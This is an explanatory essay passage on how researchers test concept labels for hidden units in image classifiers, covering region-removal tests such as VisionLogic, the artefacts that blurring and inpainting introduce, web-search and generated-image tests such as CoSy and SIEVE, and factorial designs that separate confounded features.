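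Score-CAM multiplies the image by each channel's grid in turn, so that only the places where the channel is active stay visible. It then gives more weight to channels whose masked image activates the unit strongly, so it needs no gradients.

Blurring the boxes produces the image

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ G(x),

where m is 1 inside the boxes and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and G(x) is a copy of the whole image blurred with a radius of 20 pixels. The method accepts the first set of boxes for which

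a(x) ≥ T  and  a(x′) < T.

Geng and colleagues tried this on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, using 100 ImageNet photographs for each. They tested every predicate that was true of a photograph and whose unit had been selected for it:

| | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicates tested | 276 | 129 |
| Region found with Grad-CAM alone | 242 (87.7%) | 95 (73.6%) |
| Region found with Score-CAM alone | 254 (92.0%) | 109 (84.5%) |
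| Region found with Grad-CAM, then Score-CAM | 274 (99.3%) | 116 (89.9%) |
| Median share of the image inside the boxes | 24.0% | 46.3% |

The combined search (last row) almost always finds something, but the regions are big, often bigger than the beak in most photographs of birds. In half of the successful tests on ResNet-50, the boxes covered more than 46% of the photograph, and in a quarter of them more than 70%.

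### Random boxes work nearly as well

As a control, the researchers also placed a rectangle at random at every step of the search, with about the same area and proportions as the region enclosing the guided boxes. For ResNet-50, the random rectangles made 105 of the 129 predicates false (81.4%), compared with 89.9% for the guided boxes. The guided search did better on ViT-B/16 too. Its regions were also smaller than the random search's on both networks, with a median of 24.0% of the image compared with 27.9% on ViT-B/16, and 46.3% compared with 60.7% on ResNet-50.

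Geng and colleagues reasonably conclude that the heatmaps are a useful guide. But the control makes an accepted region weaker evidence for a label. If blurring a random part of the photograph usually switches the unit off, then the unit switching off when the beak is blurred is little evidence that it detects beaks.

Random boxes do so well partly because they get many tries. Each search can test up to 11 boxes for each of two heatmap methods, or 22 in total, and succeeds if any one of them works. If each box had a 7.4% chance of working, independently of the others, at least one of 22 would work 82% of the time. Size also helps, because a box that covers half of a photograph will usually hide some of the main object wherever it lands. In ResNet-50, each of these units is an average over a grid of positions, so hiding any area where the channel is active lowers that average.

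The test would be more specific if the researcher tested each region once and compared the sizes of the drops. Suppose blurring the beak lowered the activation by 80%, and blurring equally large boxes elsewhere on the bird lowered it by 10% on average. That would be good evidence that the unit depends on something in the beak region. Counting how many predicates became false can't provide that evidence.

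The threshold causes a related problem, because the size of an accepted region depends partly on how far above the threshold the unit's activation started. Suppose that T is 2.1. In one photograph, the activation starts at 2.2 and a blurred box lowers it to 2.0, a fall of 9%, so the method accepts the box. In another photograph, the activation starts at 8.0 and a box lowers it to 2.4, a fall of 70%. The method rejects this box and tries a larger one, although the 70% fall is far stronger evidence that the region matters.

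The threshold comes from the single photograph with the lowest activation in the collection. One unusual photograph can therefore lower it, and the search then needs a larger fall in activation for all the others. Reporting a(x) and a(x′) with each region would fix most of this, because readers could see how much the unit's activation changed.

### From a box to the word "beak"

Once VisionLogic has accepted a region, a segmentation model separates the foreground from the background and colours in the foreground inside the boxes. Geng and colleagues then look at many of these pictures and themselves name what keeps appearing. For unit 489 of ResNet-50, they saw the beaks of jays, vultures, kites and other birds, so they describe the unit as encoding bird beaks.

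The blurring tests the boxes, and people then choose the label by eye. The coloured areas make the label look more precise than the test was. Geng and colleagues deliberately didn't test these areas on their own, because the unit might also need the object's outline or its surroundings. A box around a beak can also contain the eyes and some of the head's feathers, so "beak", "bird's face" and "eye next to a beak" would fit the accepted regions equally well. Top images have the same problem, except that here the candidates have to be inside the boxes. Hiding the beak and the eyes separately, with masks of the same size, would narrow the candidates further, as would an edit that removes only the beak.

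The method also blurs all the boxes for a predicate at the same time. In one photograph of a squirrel, the region for unit 1916 included both the tail and the paws. The unit may need both, or respond to either, or need only the tail, with the paws happening to be in the same set of boxes. Testing each box alone, and then both together, would distinguish these possibilities, as in the table of toy units.

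Unit 1878 is harder to label. Its accepted regions showed foxes' ears in some categories and church tops in others. In a photograph of two foxes, the region included both pairs of ears. Geng and colleagues treat this as a polysemantic unit, but point out that ears and church tops are both triangular, which may explain why the network uses one unit for both. If so, "pointed shape" might be a better label than "fox ears or church tops".

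Removing regions from photographs of foxes and churches can't show whether a unit detects pointed shapes in general or only fox ears and church tops, because hiding an ear also hides a triangle. Testing the unit on pictures of tents and slices of pizza can help, since these should activate a unit for pointed shapes but not one for fox ears and church tops.

### Do the regions help people?

Geng and colleagues tested whether VisionLogic's regions help people understand a network. They recruited 531 people and analysed the answers of the 465 who passed the screening. Participants saw photographs with the network's answers and tried to work out how it decided. They then predicted its answers for new photographs, without any explanations. Each person went through three rounds of training, with 5, 10 and 15 photographs, and was tested on seven new ones after each.

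There were three tasks: telling huskies from wolves, otters from beavers, and kit foxes from red foxes. One group saw no explanations during training, and another saw saliency maps. The other groups saw boxes from VisionLogic or from one of two older methods for finding concepts, ACE and CRAFT. Each score is a group's average accuracy divided by that of the group without explanations, so 1 means that the explanations made no difference:

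| Task | Saliency maps | ACE | CRAFT | VisionLogic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Husky or wolf | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| Otter or beaver | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The husky task, which was about spotting a bias in the network, gave the clearest result. By the last round, people who saw VisionLogic's boxes were 91% accurate, compared with 70% for people who saw no explanations, and they did significantly better than every other group. In the otter task, the VisionLogic group did significantly better than the ACE and CRAFT groups but not the group without explanations, which was already close to 90% accurate. In the fox task, which was about understanding the network's failures, no group did better than the one without explanations. The groups were small, with 18 to 35 people seeing VisionLogic's boxes in each task.

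The husky result is good evidence that the regions can be useful, but it isn't evidence that unit 489 detects beaks, because participants predicted the network's final answer and didn't have to say what a unit responds to. A large box could help with that prediction even if it contains much more than the thing that activates the unit. For example, a box that includes a lot of background could help someone notice that the network relies on backgrounds.

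### Blurring, greying out and repainting

Even with a small, well-placed box, the activation could fall because of the blur itself, since networks are trained on ordinary photographs, which don't contain blurred rectangles. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a change in activation "may reflect intervention artifacts as well as the removal of relevant visual evidence", and they call distinguishing the two an open challenge.

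Such artefacts can have large effects. Jain, Salman and colleagues found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) that blacking out small squares of a photograph makes ResNet-50 favour a few unrelated categories, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network seems to respond to the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first, and once a quarter of the image was gone, most predictions had little to do with the original. Other fills and shapes led to similar conclusions.

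Jain and colleagues also tested LIME, a method that ranks the regions of an image by hiding random sets of them. For ResNet-50, blacking out the regions that LIME ranked highest changed the prediction about as quickly as blacking out regions in a random order. This resembles the result with VisionLogic's random boxes on the same kind of network. But Jain and colleagues tracked the predicted category, so their experiments don't show how far a hidden unit's activation would fall.

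What to put in place of the removed region is therefore an important choice. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, compared four options. They took 1,000 photographs of birds, outlined the bird in each with a segmentation model, and replaced the pixels inside the outline. If the replacement removed the bird, a classifier should no longer be able to name the species:

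| Inside the bird's outline | Photographs still classified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| the original bird | 92.3% |
| a blurred copy | 26.4% |
| grey | 13.3% |
| background painted by a generative model | 8.9% |
| random noise | 4.4% |

Blurring removed the least, leaving the bird's shape and rough colours. Even when 2,000 photographs were blurred from edge to edge, with a radius of 10 pixels (half of VisionLogic's), the average confidence in the correct category was still 0.32. So a blurred snout may still keep a snout detector active. Grey removes the colours but leaves a silhouette.

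The low number for noise doesn't make it the best choice, because a bird-shaped patch of noise would be very strange in a photograph. The classifier could fail because the bird is gone or because the noise confuses it. Another of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples shows how the replacement itself can confuse a classifier. Covering part of a freight car with a grey square lowered the classifier's confidence in "freight car" from 0.83 to 0.39. Greying out the background and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. Taken literally, this would mean the background matters more than the car.

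Blurring the snout can mislead the researcher in two ways. If too much of the snout stays visible, the activation stays high and the researcher wrongly concludes that the unit doesn't depend on snouts. The blurred box can also disturb the network and lower the activation, which makes the unit appear to depend on snouts when it doesn't.

Inpainting, in which a generative model paints over the region, produces the most natural images. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends it over masking and blurring for this reason. But it is also the hardest method to control, because the model paints whatever is likely to appear in those surroundings. When Agarwal and Nguyen used a model to fill in the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. This is especially a problem for units that seem to detect a body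 part, since a model filling in a dog's missing snout may well paint another snout.

Small leftovers can have the same effect. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) shows a photograph of three rose hips, one of which the inpainting model was supposed to remove. The mask followed the fruit's outline but left a thin border visible, which led the model to paint the fruit again. Widening the mask by eight pixels solved the problem, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. However, a wider mask also removes more of the object's surroundings, which for a snout usually include the eyes.

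Conclusions can depend on the choice of fill. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) ranked several heatmap methods by blurring the regions they highlighted, and the ranking changed when the blur was replaced with the average colour. One precaution is to repeat the test with another fill. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) did this in a study of how removing objects changes the way 19 models describe a scene. The researchers were concerned that their results might reflect how the inpainting model tends to fill gaps, or changes it had made outside the mask. They remade all the images with a second inpainting model of a very different design, and the main findings still held.

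The equivalent test for a unit would be to hide the snout with blur, grey and two inpainting models in turn, and to do the same to a region of equal size that contains neither snout nor eyes. If the activation falls every time the snout is hidden but hardly falls when the other region is, the drop is hard to attribute to an artefact of the hiding method.

Another option is to change the network. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of their squares blacked out, after which its predictions were much steadier. But the retrained network has different weights, so its units may not be the ones the researcher wanted to label. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) keeps the network unchanged and adjusts its final scores with a small correction, trained to make predictions on masked images match those on the originals.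 This takes little compute and worked well on medical images, but the correction is applied after the hidden units, so it doesn't change their activations.

Vision transformers allow a neater solution. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, but a transformer takes a set of patch vectors, so the researcher can leave out the patches that cover the snout. When Jain and colleagues left patches out of the input to a small vision transformer, the model usually kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image missing, and otherwise tended to predict a related category. Blacking out pixels is riskier. In an example from Sridhar and colleagues, a transformer correctly classified a brain scan as containing a tumour, but classified it as healthy after they blacked out irrelevant patches, although the tumour was still visible.

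Leaving patches out seems the best method to try first on a unit in a transformer, although the evidence for it comes from category predictions rather than individual units. The method can also only remove whole patches, so a snout and an eye in the same patch can't be removed separately.

### When the active patch isn't the cause

It's harder to know which region of the image to remove with a transformer. In a convolutional network, the place where a channel is active is a reasonable guide, but a transformer's self-attention mixes information from across the image, so a feature can be active at one patch because of something on the other side of the image.

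Han and colleagues found a "Despair" feature with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on CLIP's image network. Its most active patch was on the empty floor, so someone who labelled the feature from that patch might call it "floor". Han and colleagues traced the activation back through the network to the part of the image where pills had spilled.

Their method, CaFE, gives every patch of the input image a score for how much it contributed to the feature's activation. They call the resulting map the feature's effective receptive field, borrowing the term from convolutional networks. CaFE can use several attribution methods to calculate the scores:

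- The plain gradient measures how much the feature would change if a patch changed slightly.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank one to the real one.
- KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by switching sets of patches on and off.
- AttnLRP starts with the feature's activation and divides it among the numbers that produced it, layer by layer, until it has assigned all of it to input patches.

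The plain gradient can miss the part of an image that activates a unit. If a snout fully activates the unit and a slightly different snout would activate it just as much, the gradient at the snout is zero.

An attribution map is a calculation about the network and can be wrong, so Han and colleagues checked theirs with an intervention. They pasted patches from the original photograph into a blank image, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured how quickly the feature's activation came back. They compared this with pasting in patches in order of the feature's activation at each one.

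To see how the scoring works, imagine a photograph in which a feature's activation is 10. Suppose that with the attribution order, the activation after one, two, three and four patches is 4, 9, 10 and 10, while with the activation order it is 0, 1, 4 and 10. The averages are 8.25 and 3.75, so the attribution order found the important patches sooner. (The real test uses the area under the whole curve, which amounts to nearly the same thing.)

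The attribution order clearly did better in the layers tested, and AttnLRP did best of the four methods. The attribution order even helped a little for features that are active in the right place. This is decent evidence that the maps point to patches that matter. The test has an extreme form of the artefact problem, since a few patches on a blank background look nothing like a photograph. But both orders use the same blank background, so comparing them is fairer than relying on either result alone.

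Removing patches tests whether the unit needs them, while pasting them in tests whether they are enough to restore the activation, at least on a blank background. A handful of patches may be enough even if they are not all necessary. Testing whether the "Despair" feature needs both the pills and the frowning face, as Han and colleagues believe, would take four versions of the photograph, with only the pills, only the face, both, or neither. If they are right, only the version with both should activate the feature. An attribution map can't replace this test, because it highlights both parts whether the feature needs them together or responds to each separately.

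Han and colleagues looked through the first 100 SAE features in each layer and flagged those whose most active patches didn't match the attribution map. They found few before layer 9, all active only at the class token, which has no location in the image. The share rose in later layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22. Some of the flagged features tracked abstract things, such as "knight in armour" or "three". It makes sense that "three" has no patch of its own, because a count depends on several objects at once.

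The 14% figure is rough. It comes from only the first 100 features, so the true share in that layer could plausibly be from about 9% to 22%, even if those features are typical of the rest. The researchers also compared the active patches with an attribution map by eye, which they admit is subjective, and the map may be wrong. Still, the figure means that for most features, even late in the network, the active patches are roughly where the cause is. Checking is worthwhile mainly because a feature's activation doesn't show whether it is one of the exceptions.

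Features of the class token always need this kind of tracing, since they have no location to start from. Gu and colleagues use the gradient for this. They calculate how sensitive a class-token feature is to each patch's vector and keep the smallest set of patches that accounts for at least 80% of the total. Then they ask which SAE features at those patches are responsible. Write z for the activation of a patch feature at patch p, and q for how much the class-token feature would change if the patch's vector moved in that patch feature's direction. The patch feature's score is

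score = Σ_p |z · q|,

so it is high only for features that are both present in the image and able to influence the target. Taking absolute values stops a positive effect at one patch from cancelling a negative effect at another.

This could help where a heatmap can't, because removing a patch of feathers removes both its colour and its texture. If the researcher already knows what the patch features stand for, the scores can suggest which property matters, but the features' labels need testing too.

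## Do new images of the concept activate the unit?

Removing regions tests a label on photographs that already activate the unit. Researchers can also test it on new images, gathered using only the label. If a unit detects snouts, someone who has never seen its top images should be able to collect pictures of snouts and find that most of them activate it. A label that only describes an accident of the probing dataset should fail this test.

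Researchers can test a label by collecting new images of the concept, from a web search or an image generator, and measuring what share of them activate the unit. This share is the label's precision. The unit's top images can't provide this test, because researchers choose them for their high activations and then look for a shared concept. Raters who judge those images measure the label's recall.

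### Searching the web for the label

In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues used Google Images to test labels for hidden units. They trained a ResNet to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchen, highway and street, and studied the 64 units in its last hidden layer. Fourteen of these were never active, which left 50 to label.

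Their labels come from concept induction, a form of automated logical reasoning:

1. Run 1,370 photographs through the network. For each unit, the positive examples are those with at least 80% of the unit's maximum activation, and the negative examples are those with at most 20%.
2. Link the objects that annotators listed for each photograph to a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia.
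3. Search for a class, or a combination such as "mountain AND bushes", that fits the positive examples but not the negative ones.

The search ranks labels by coverage:

coverage = (positives that fit the label + negatives that don't) / (all positives and negatives).

Coverage is the same as accuracy, so it can also be misleadingly high when a concept is rare. If only 5 of 1,000 photographs are positive, a label that fits none of the 1,000 still has a coverage of 0.995. All 50 labels had a coverage above 0.96, but this is weak evidence that they were right.

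As a harder test, the researchers searched the web for each label, downloaded up to about 200 images, and ran 80% of them through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if more than 80% of those images activated the unit. Only 20 of the 50 labels passed. One unit was labelled "paper towels AND jar" with a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 images found for that label activated the unit.

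The researchers ran a Mann-Whitney test on the remaining images. The test ranks images by how strongly they activate the unit and checks whether those found with the unit's own label rank higher than those found with other labels, by more than chance would explain. Nineteen of the 20 confirmed labels passed. The exception was "building", whose unit was active for 81% of the building images but also for 73% of the others.

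### The crosswalk unit

Unit 1 had the label "cross walk". In the first test, 165 of the 186 images found with that label (88.7%) activated it, compared with 28.9% of the images found with other labels. In the second test, 43 of 47 crosswalk images (91.5%) activated it, with a mean activation of 4.17 and a median of 4.13. The other images had a mean of 0.67 and a median of zero.

"Activated" almost certainly means "above zero" here, though the published accounts differ. An earlier preprint by Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, gives a cut-off of 8.72, which is 80% of the unit's maximum of 10.90. That can't be right, because if 43 of the 47 images had reached 8.72, the mean would be at least 7.98 even if the other four had an activation of zero, which is higher than the reported mean.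 The journal version drops this cut-off from its description of the test, though some table captions still mention 80%. Another of its tables gives 88.8% as the share of crosswalk images with any activation above zero, which is almost the same as 43 out of 47.

Confirmation is much easier than the preprint suggests. For example, the label "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a motorway) passed because 95.5% of its images activated unit 43, but 85.0% of the images for other labels also activated it.

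The case for the crosswalk unit is stronger than that, because images found by searching for crosswalks also tend to produce larger activations than other images do. In the second test, half of the crosswalk images reached at least 38% of the unit's maximum activation, while only 1.5% of the images for other labels exceeded 40%.

That still doesn't show what in those images activates the unit. Some images from other labels also activated it, including ones found by searching for central reservations, fire hydrants, and roads with cars. Dalal and colleagues suspect that other parts of the road may have triggered it. Nobody checked these images for crosswalks, so some may also have contained one.

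A rival label did about as well. In the journal version, the researchers also asked GPT-4 to label the units from lists of the objects in positive and negative photographs. For unit 1, it proposed "street scene":

| Label for unit 1 | Images of the concept that activated it | Other images that activated it | Median activation for the concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cross walk | 91.5% | 28.9% | 4.13 |
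| street scene | 90.5% | 30.4% | 4.20 |
| restaurants (from CLIP-Dissect) | 32.1% | 33.9% | not tested |

(The last row comes from the first test, which "restaurants" failed.)

The test easily rules out "restaurants", but it can't distinguish "cross walk" from "street scene", because most photographs of crosswalks show streets. The broader label may be the right one, since "street" is one of the ten categories the network learned and this layer is the last before its output. GPT-4's labels, mostly kinds of rooms and outdoor scenes, passed the 80% rule for 27 units, compared with 20 for concept induction. Dalal and colleagues still prefer concept induction, partly because it produced more distinct labels that passed both tests (19, compared with 12 for GPT-4). But if many of these units respond to scenes, more varied labels aren't necessarily better. A more direct test would compare images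 of streets with and without crosswalks.

The method seems to transfer to other networks. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) repeated it with a different network, InceptionV3, and a different collection of scenes, SUN2012. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 units, and 29 of those also passed the Mann-Whitney test. They again found a crosswalk unit, which was active for 81.3% of the crosswalk images and 23.4% of the others.

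But the replication has the same problem with broad and narrow labels. Six of the 32 confirmed units are labelled "snowy mountain", which is nearly the name of one of the network's ten categories. Another is labelled "broccoli AND cheese", and 93.8% of the images found for that label activated the unit. Since the network learned to recognise kitchens and dining rooms, the unit could be responding to food in general, or to plates.

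### How often is an active unit wrong?

To tell users how far to trust a unit as a detector, Dalal and colleagues also measured how often images without its concept activate it. They called this the error margin. For example, 12.4% of the images that didn't come from a search for "buffet" activated unit 62 above 20% of its maximum. They concluded that when the unit is this active, inferring that a buffet is present will be wrong at most about 12.4% of the time.

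Most images that activate the unit could still show no buffet, because buffets are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 photographs show one. About 123 of the other 990 would activate the unit this strongly, so even if all ten buffet photographs did too, more than 90% of the active images would show no buffet. The error margin is the share of images without the concept that activate the unit, but a user who sees that the unit is active needs to know the share of active images that lack the concept.

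The margin also depends on which images without the concept are used for comparison. The researchers had people annotate 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, the collection used for training. Of those without a crosswalk, 9.8% activated unit 1 above 40% of its maximum, compared with 1.5% of the web images. This could be because the web images came from searches for things like saucepans and soap dishes, which are easy to tell apart from a crosswalk.

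### CoSy: generating the images

An image generator can draw a picture for almost any phrase, including long ones that would confuse a search engine. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, used this to compare labelling methods. They inserted each label into a prompt, such as "realistic photo of a close up of [label]", and generated 50 pictures. They then compared the unit's activations for these with its activations for a control set of ordinary photographs, using two scores:

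AUC = share of pairs (one generated picture, one control photograph) in which the generated picture activates the unit more

MAD = (mean for generated pictures − mean for control photographs) / standard deviation for control photographs

A random label would get an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect label would get 1. This AUC sorts the images by activation, while the AUC discussed earlier sorted them by how strongly the concept is present. MAD, the mean activation difference, has no upper limit. If the unit's activation averages 5 on the generated pictures and 1 on the photographs, and the standard deviation is 2, then MAD is (5 − 1) / 2 = 2.

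Kopf and colleagues first checked the method on the output units of four classifiers, where the correct label for each unit is known. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random labels. Generated pictures activated these units slightly more than photographs of the same category did, but the two ranges overlapped a lot. This suggests that generated pictures can stand in for photographs, at least for whole objects that the classifier was trained to label.

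They then tested labels for 50 random units near the end of each of six networks. These are the average AUCs:

| Network (training data) | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161 (Places365) | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
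| ResNet-50 (Places365) | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, so it has an advantage on that score. On MAD, CLIP-Dissect did better than INVERT in every network except ViT-B/16. MILAN did little better than chance on either score. In ResNet-18, labels for earlier layers generally scored lower than labels for later ones, whichever method produced them.

A label with an AUC of 0.95 can correctly name a concept that activates the unit and still leave out nearly everything else that does. If the control set has 50,000 photographs, an AUC of 0.95 means that about 2,500 of them activate the unit more than a typical generated picture does, but a concept found in 0.1% of the photographs appears in only 50. A high AUC is therefore compatible with the result in *Beyond Top Activations*, where CLIP-Dissect's labels had an average correlation of only 0.10 to 0.15 with activations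 in similar layers.

### SIEVE: discarding labels that fail

CoSy scores labels that other methods produced. SIEVE, presented in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, uses generated images to decide which labels to keep. It first selects units that respond much more strongly to some images than to most, requiring the 99th percentile of a unit's activations to be at least ten times the median. It then crops each unit's top 20 images to the most active region and groups similar crops. For each group, CLIP picks the two best-fitting phrases from a list.

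Each phrase then goes to an image generator. Let T be the activation that only 1% of the images in the probing dataset exceed. The phrase's activation rate is

rate = share of the generated pictures with a(x) > T.

This is much stricter than asking whether the activation is above zero, since a random photograph would pass only 1% of the time.

Generating new images can help choose between labels that both fit a unit's top images. The top images for unit 162, in a late layer of ResNet-18, suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Images generated for the first phrase had an activation rate of 0.26, and those for the second had a rate of 0.98.

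Beards may still be relevant to the unit, because a rate of 0.26 is 26 times the rate for ordinary photographs. Some of the bearded animals may have had curly coats, or the unit may respond to curly hair wherever it grows.

For ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had a mean activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect. But SIEVE discards every label whose rate is below the initial mean and recalculates the mean from the rest. This would raise SIEVE's figure even if its labels were initially no better than CLIP-Dissect's. Suppose five labels have rates of 30%, 50%, 60%, 80% and 90%, for a mean of 62%. Discarding those below the mean leaves 80% and 90%, for a mean of 85%.

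Without this step, SIEVE's mean was 72.9%, so the filter accounts for about 13 of the 28 percentage points between SIEVE and CLIP-Dissect. The other 15 may not all reflect better labels either, because SIEVE also skips units without a clear preference, which are probably the hardest to label.

Labels for output units are a more independent check because the correct category names are known. Each label is scored by how close its meaning is to the correct name, measured with CLIP. SIEVE scored 0.791 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.787, so SIEVE's large lead almost disappears. Without the filter, SIEVE scored 0.766, which suggests that the filter removes some wrong labels.

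Discarding labels that fail a test is sensible, but the score used to choose the labels shouldn't also be used to report how good they are. Scoring the surviving labels on a second batch of generated pictures would remove the part of the gain that comes from pictures that scored well by chance. Applying the same filter to CLIP-Dissect's labels and reporting how many units end up with no label would make the comparison fairer.

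### A generated snout comes with a dog

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* describes generating pictures from a label as an intervention, but the pictures differ from the control photographs in many ways besides the concept. A generator is trained on ordinary images, so a request for a dog's snout will usually produce the fur and eyes as well.

Most of the toy units from earlier would therefore pass a test of the label "snout". Nearly every picture would activate the unit that responds to snouts, but also the units that respond to fur, to a snout and eyes together, or to either a snout or eyes. Photographs from a web search have the same problem.

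New images are more useful when the confounder is specific to the original dataset. If a unit labelled "lung opacity" actually responds to one hospital's markings, X-rays from other hospitals will reveal the mistake. But some confounders appear with the concept nearly everywhere, as fur does with dogs' snouts, and new images will usually include them too.

Generating pictures for rival labels can help test whether a unit detects snouts. If the rival label is "fur", the pictures can be close-ups of fur with no snout. If these activate the unit as strongly as pictures of snouts do, "snout" is probably the wrong label. It's harder to generate a snout without the rest of the face, and someone would have to check that the generator had left out the eyes. Editing an existing image gives more control over what changes.

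A low score can also result from the generator drawing the concept poorly. Kopf and colleagues point out that the concept may be missing from the generator's training data, and that abstract phrases such as "white objects" may be hard to turn into images. MILAN produced labels like "white areas" and "similar patterns", which probably explains some of its low scores. The generator could also draw unusual body parts poorly if training captions seldom mention them.

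Whether a unit activates also depends on how closely the new images resemble those the network was trained on. SIEVE's mean activation rate was 84.4% for a network trained on ordinary scenes but 75.5% for one trained on satellite images, which look very different from the generated pictures. CLIP-Dissect's rate fell from 56.9% to 43.2%. Web images can fail to activate a unit for the same reason, as most of the crosswalk images that didn't activate unit 1 were computer graphics rather than photographs.

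The wording of the prompt affects the generated pictures. Kopf and colleagues found that asking for a realistic close-up gave the pictures most similar to ImageNet photographs, while "photo of" worked better for scenes. It makes sense to try several prompts and have people confirm that the pictures show the concept before concluding that a label is wrong.

### Why generated pictures favour narrow labels

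Suppose that a unit is active for all cats and nothing else, and that 500 of 50,000 control photographs show cats. Pictures generated for "cat" would all activate the unit more strongly than the 49,500 photographs without cats, for an AUC of 0.99. Pictures generated for "black cat" would too, and would get the same AUC. The activation rate would also be the same for both labels, so the test doesn't penalise "black cat" for leaving out other cats.

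Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this bias to missing labels. The researcher knows that the generated pictures contain the concept, because it was in the prompt, but doesn't know which control photographs contain it. CoSy counts all the control photographs as examples without the concept. In the missing-labels test, the type of AUC that CoSy uses fell for only 52.8% of units, so it fails the test, as does the mean activation difference. Both scores pass the extra-labels test, so they are good at detecting labels that are too broad.

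Top images have the opposite bias, so the two tests are useful together. For the imaginary unit that is active only for pets, top images would rule out "dog", since some of them show cats, but not "animal". Generated pictures would rule out "animal", since many of them would show bears, birds and other animals that aren't pets, but not "dog".

Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on generated pictures alone and recommend scores that pass both of their tests, such as correlation and IoU. These scores require labels showing which control photographs contain the concept, which can come from raters or SigLIP, for example. One method in their survey, developed by Huang and colleagues for language models, combines generated inputs with labels from a model, so it can calculate F1.

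An easier check is to generate pictures for broader and neighbouring labels as well. If white and ginger cats activate the unit as often as black ones do, the label "black cat" is too narrow. This check covers only the alternatives that somebody thinks to try. Someone who tests only cats of different colours wouldn't discover that the unit also responds to the fronts of cars.

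## Does the unit respond to the concept or to what usually appears with it?

Pictures of dogs' snouts usually show eyes and fur too, whether they come from a web search or an image generator. To find out which of the three activates a unit, a researcher needs pictures that show some of them without the others, and that are preferably otherwise identical.

### Four versions of a face

Testing a snout against eyes takes four versions of a dog's face: one with both parts, one with only the snout, one with only the eyes, and one with neither. The researcher averages the unit's activation over many pictures of each version and calculates three numbers:

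snout effect = ½ [(both − eyes only) + (snout only − neither)]

eyes effect = ½ [(both − snout only) + (eyes only − neither)]

interaction = (both − eyes only) − (snout only − neither)

The snout effect is how much a snout adds to the activation, averaged over faces with and without eyes. The interaction is how much more a snout adds when the eyes are there. These are invented results for three of the toy units:

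| The unit responds to | Both | Snout only | Eyes only | Neither | Snout effect | Eyes effect | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a snout | 8.0 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| a snout and eyes together | 8.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| a snout or eyes | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | −7.0 |

For the snout unit, a snout adds 7.1 with or without eyes, so "snout" is a good label even though eyes contribute a little. For the unit that needs both parts, a snout adds 7.2 to a face with eyes but only 0.8 to a face without them, and the average of 4.0 is far from both. The snout-or-eyes unit has the same average effects for snout and eyes, so only the interaction distinguishes the two units. The interaction is negative for the snout-or-eyes unit because a snout adds little once the eyes are visible.

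The results also depend on chance. Suppose there are 25 separate pictures of each version, and activations within a version have a standard deviation of 2. The standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is then 0.4 for each effect and 0.8 for the interaction. An interaction of 6.4 would be unmistakable, but one of 1 could easily be noise. Making all four versions from the same photographs usually reduces the error, because differences between one dog and another cancel out.

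The design can only separate the effects of features that the researcher varies independently. If every version without a snout also has less fur, the apparent effect of the snout may be due to the fur. Varying the fur as well takes eight versions instead of four, and ten parts would take 1,024, so the researcher still has to choose which confounders to test.

### Pictures made from scratch

Researchers can change one thing at a time most easily when they create the whole image. If they render a bird from a 3D model, they can delete the beak and leave the wings, pose and background unchanged. They can also remove the beak from a photograph by blurring or masking it, but the blur or mask itself may change the unit's activation.

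Goyal and colleagues note that their causal concept effect, the difference in average output between adding a concept and removing it, also depends on the process that produces the pictures. The snout effect in the table is the causal concept effect when half of the faces have eyes. If only a fifth had eyes, the effect for the unit that needs both parts would fall from 4.0 to 0.2 × 7.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 2.1, even though the unit would be the same. Reporting all four averages is therefore more informative than reporting a single effect.

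The researchers used a classifier's score as the output. They tested drawings of coloured bars, and also photographs of bathrooms and showers into which they pasted a cut-out object, always at the same size and in the same place. They chose bathrooms and showers because the two are easy to confuse. When the categories were easier to tell apart, the classifier learned to ignore the object, so its effect on the score was zero.

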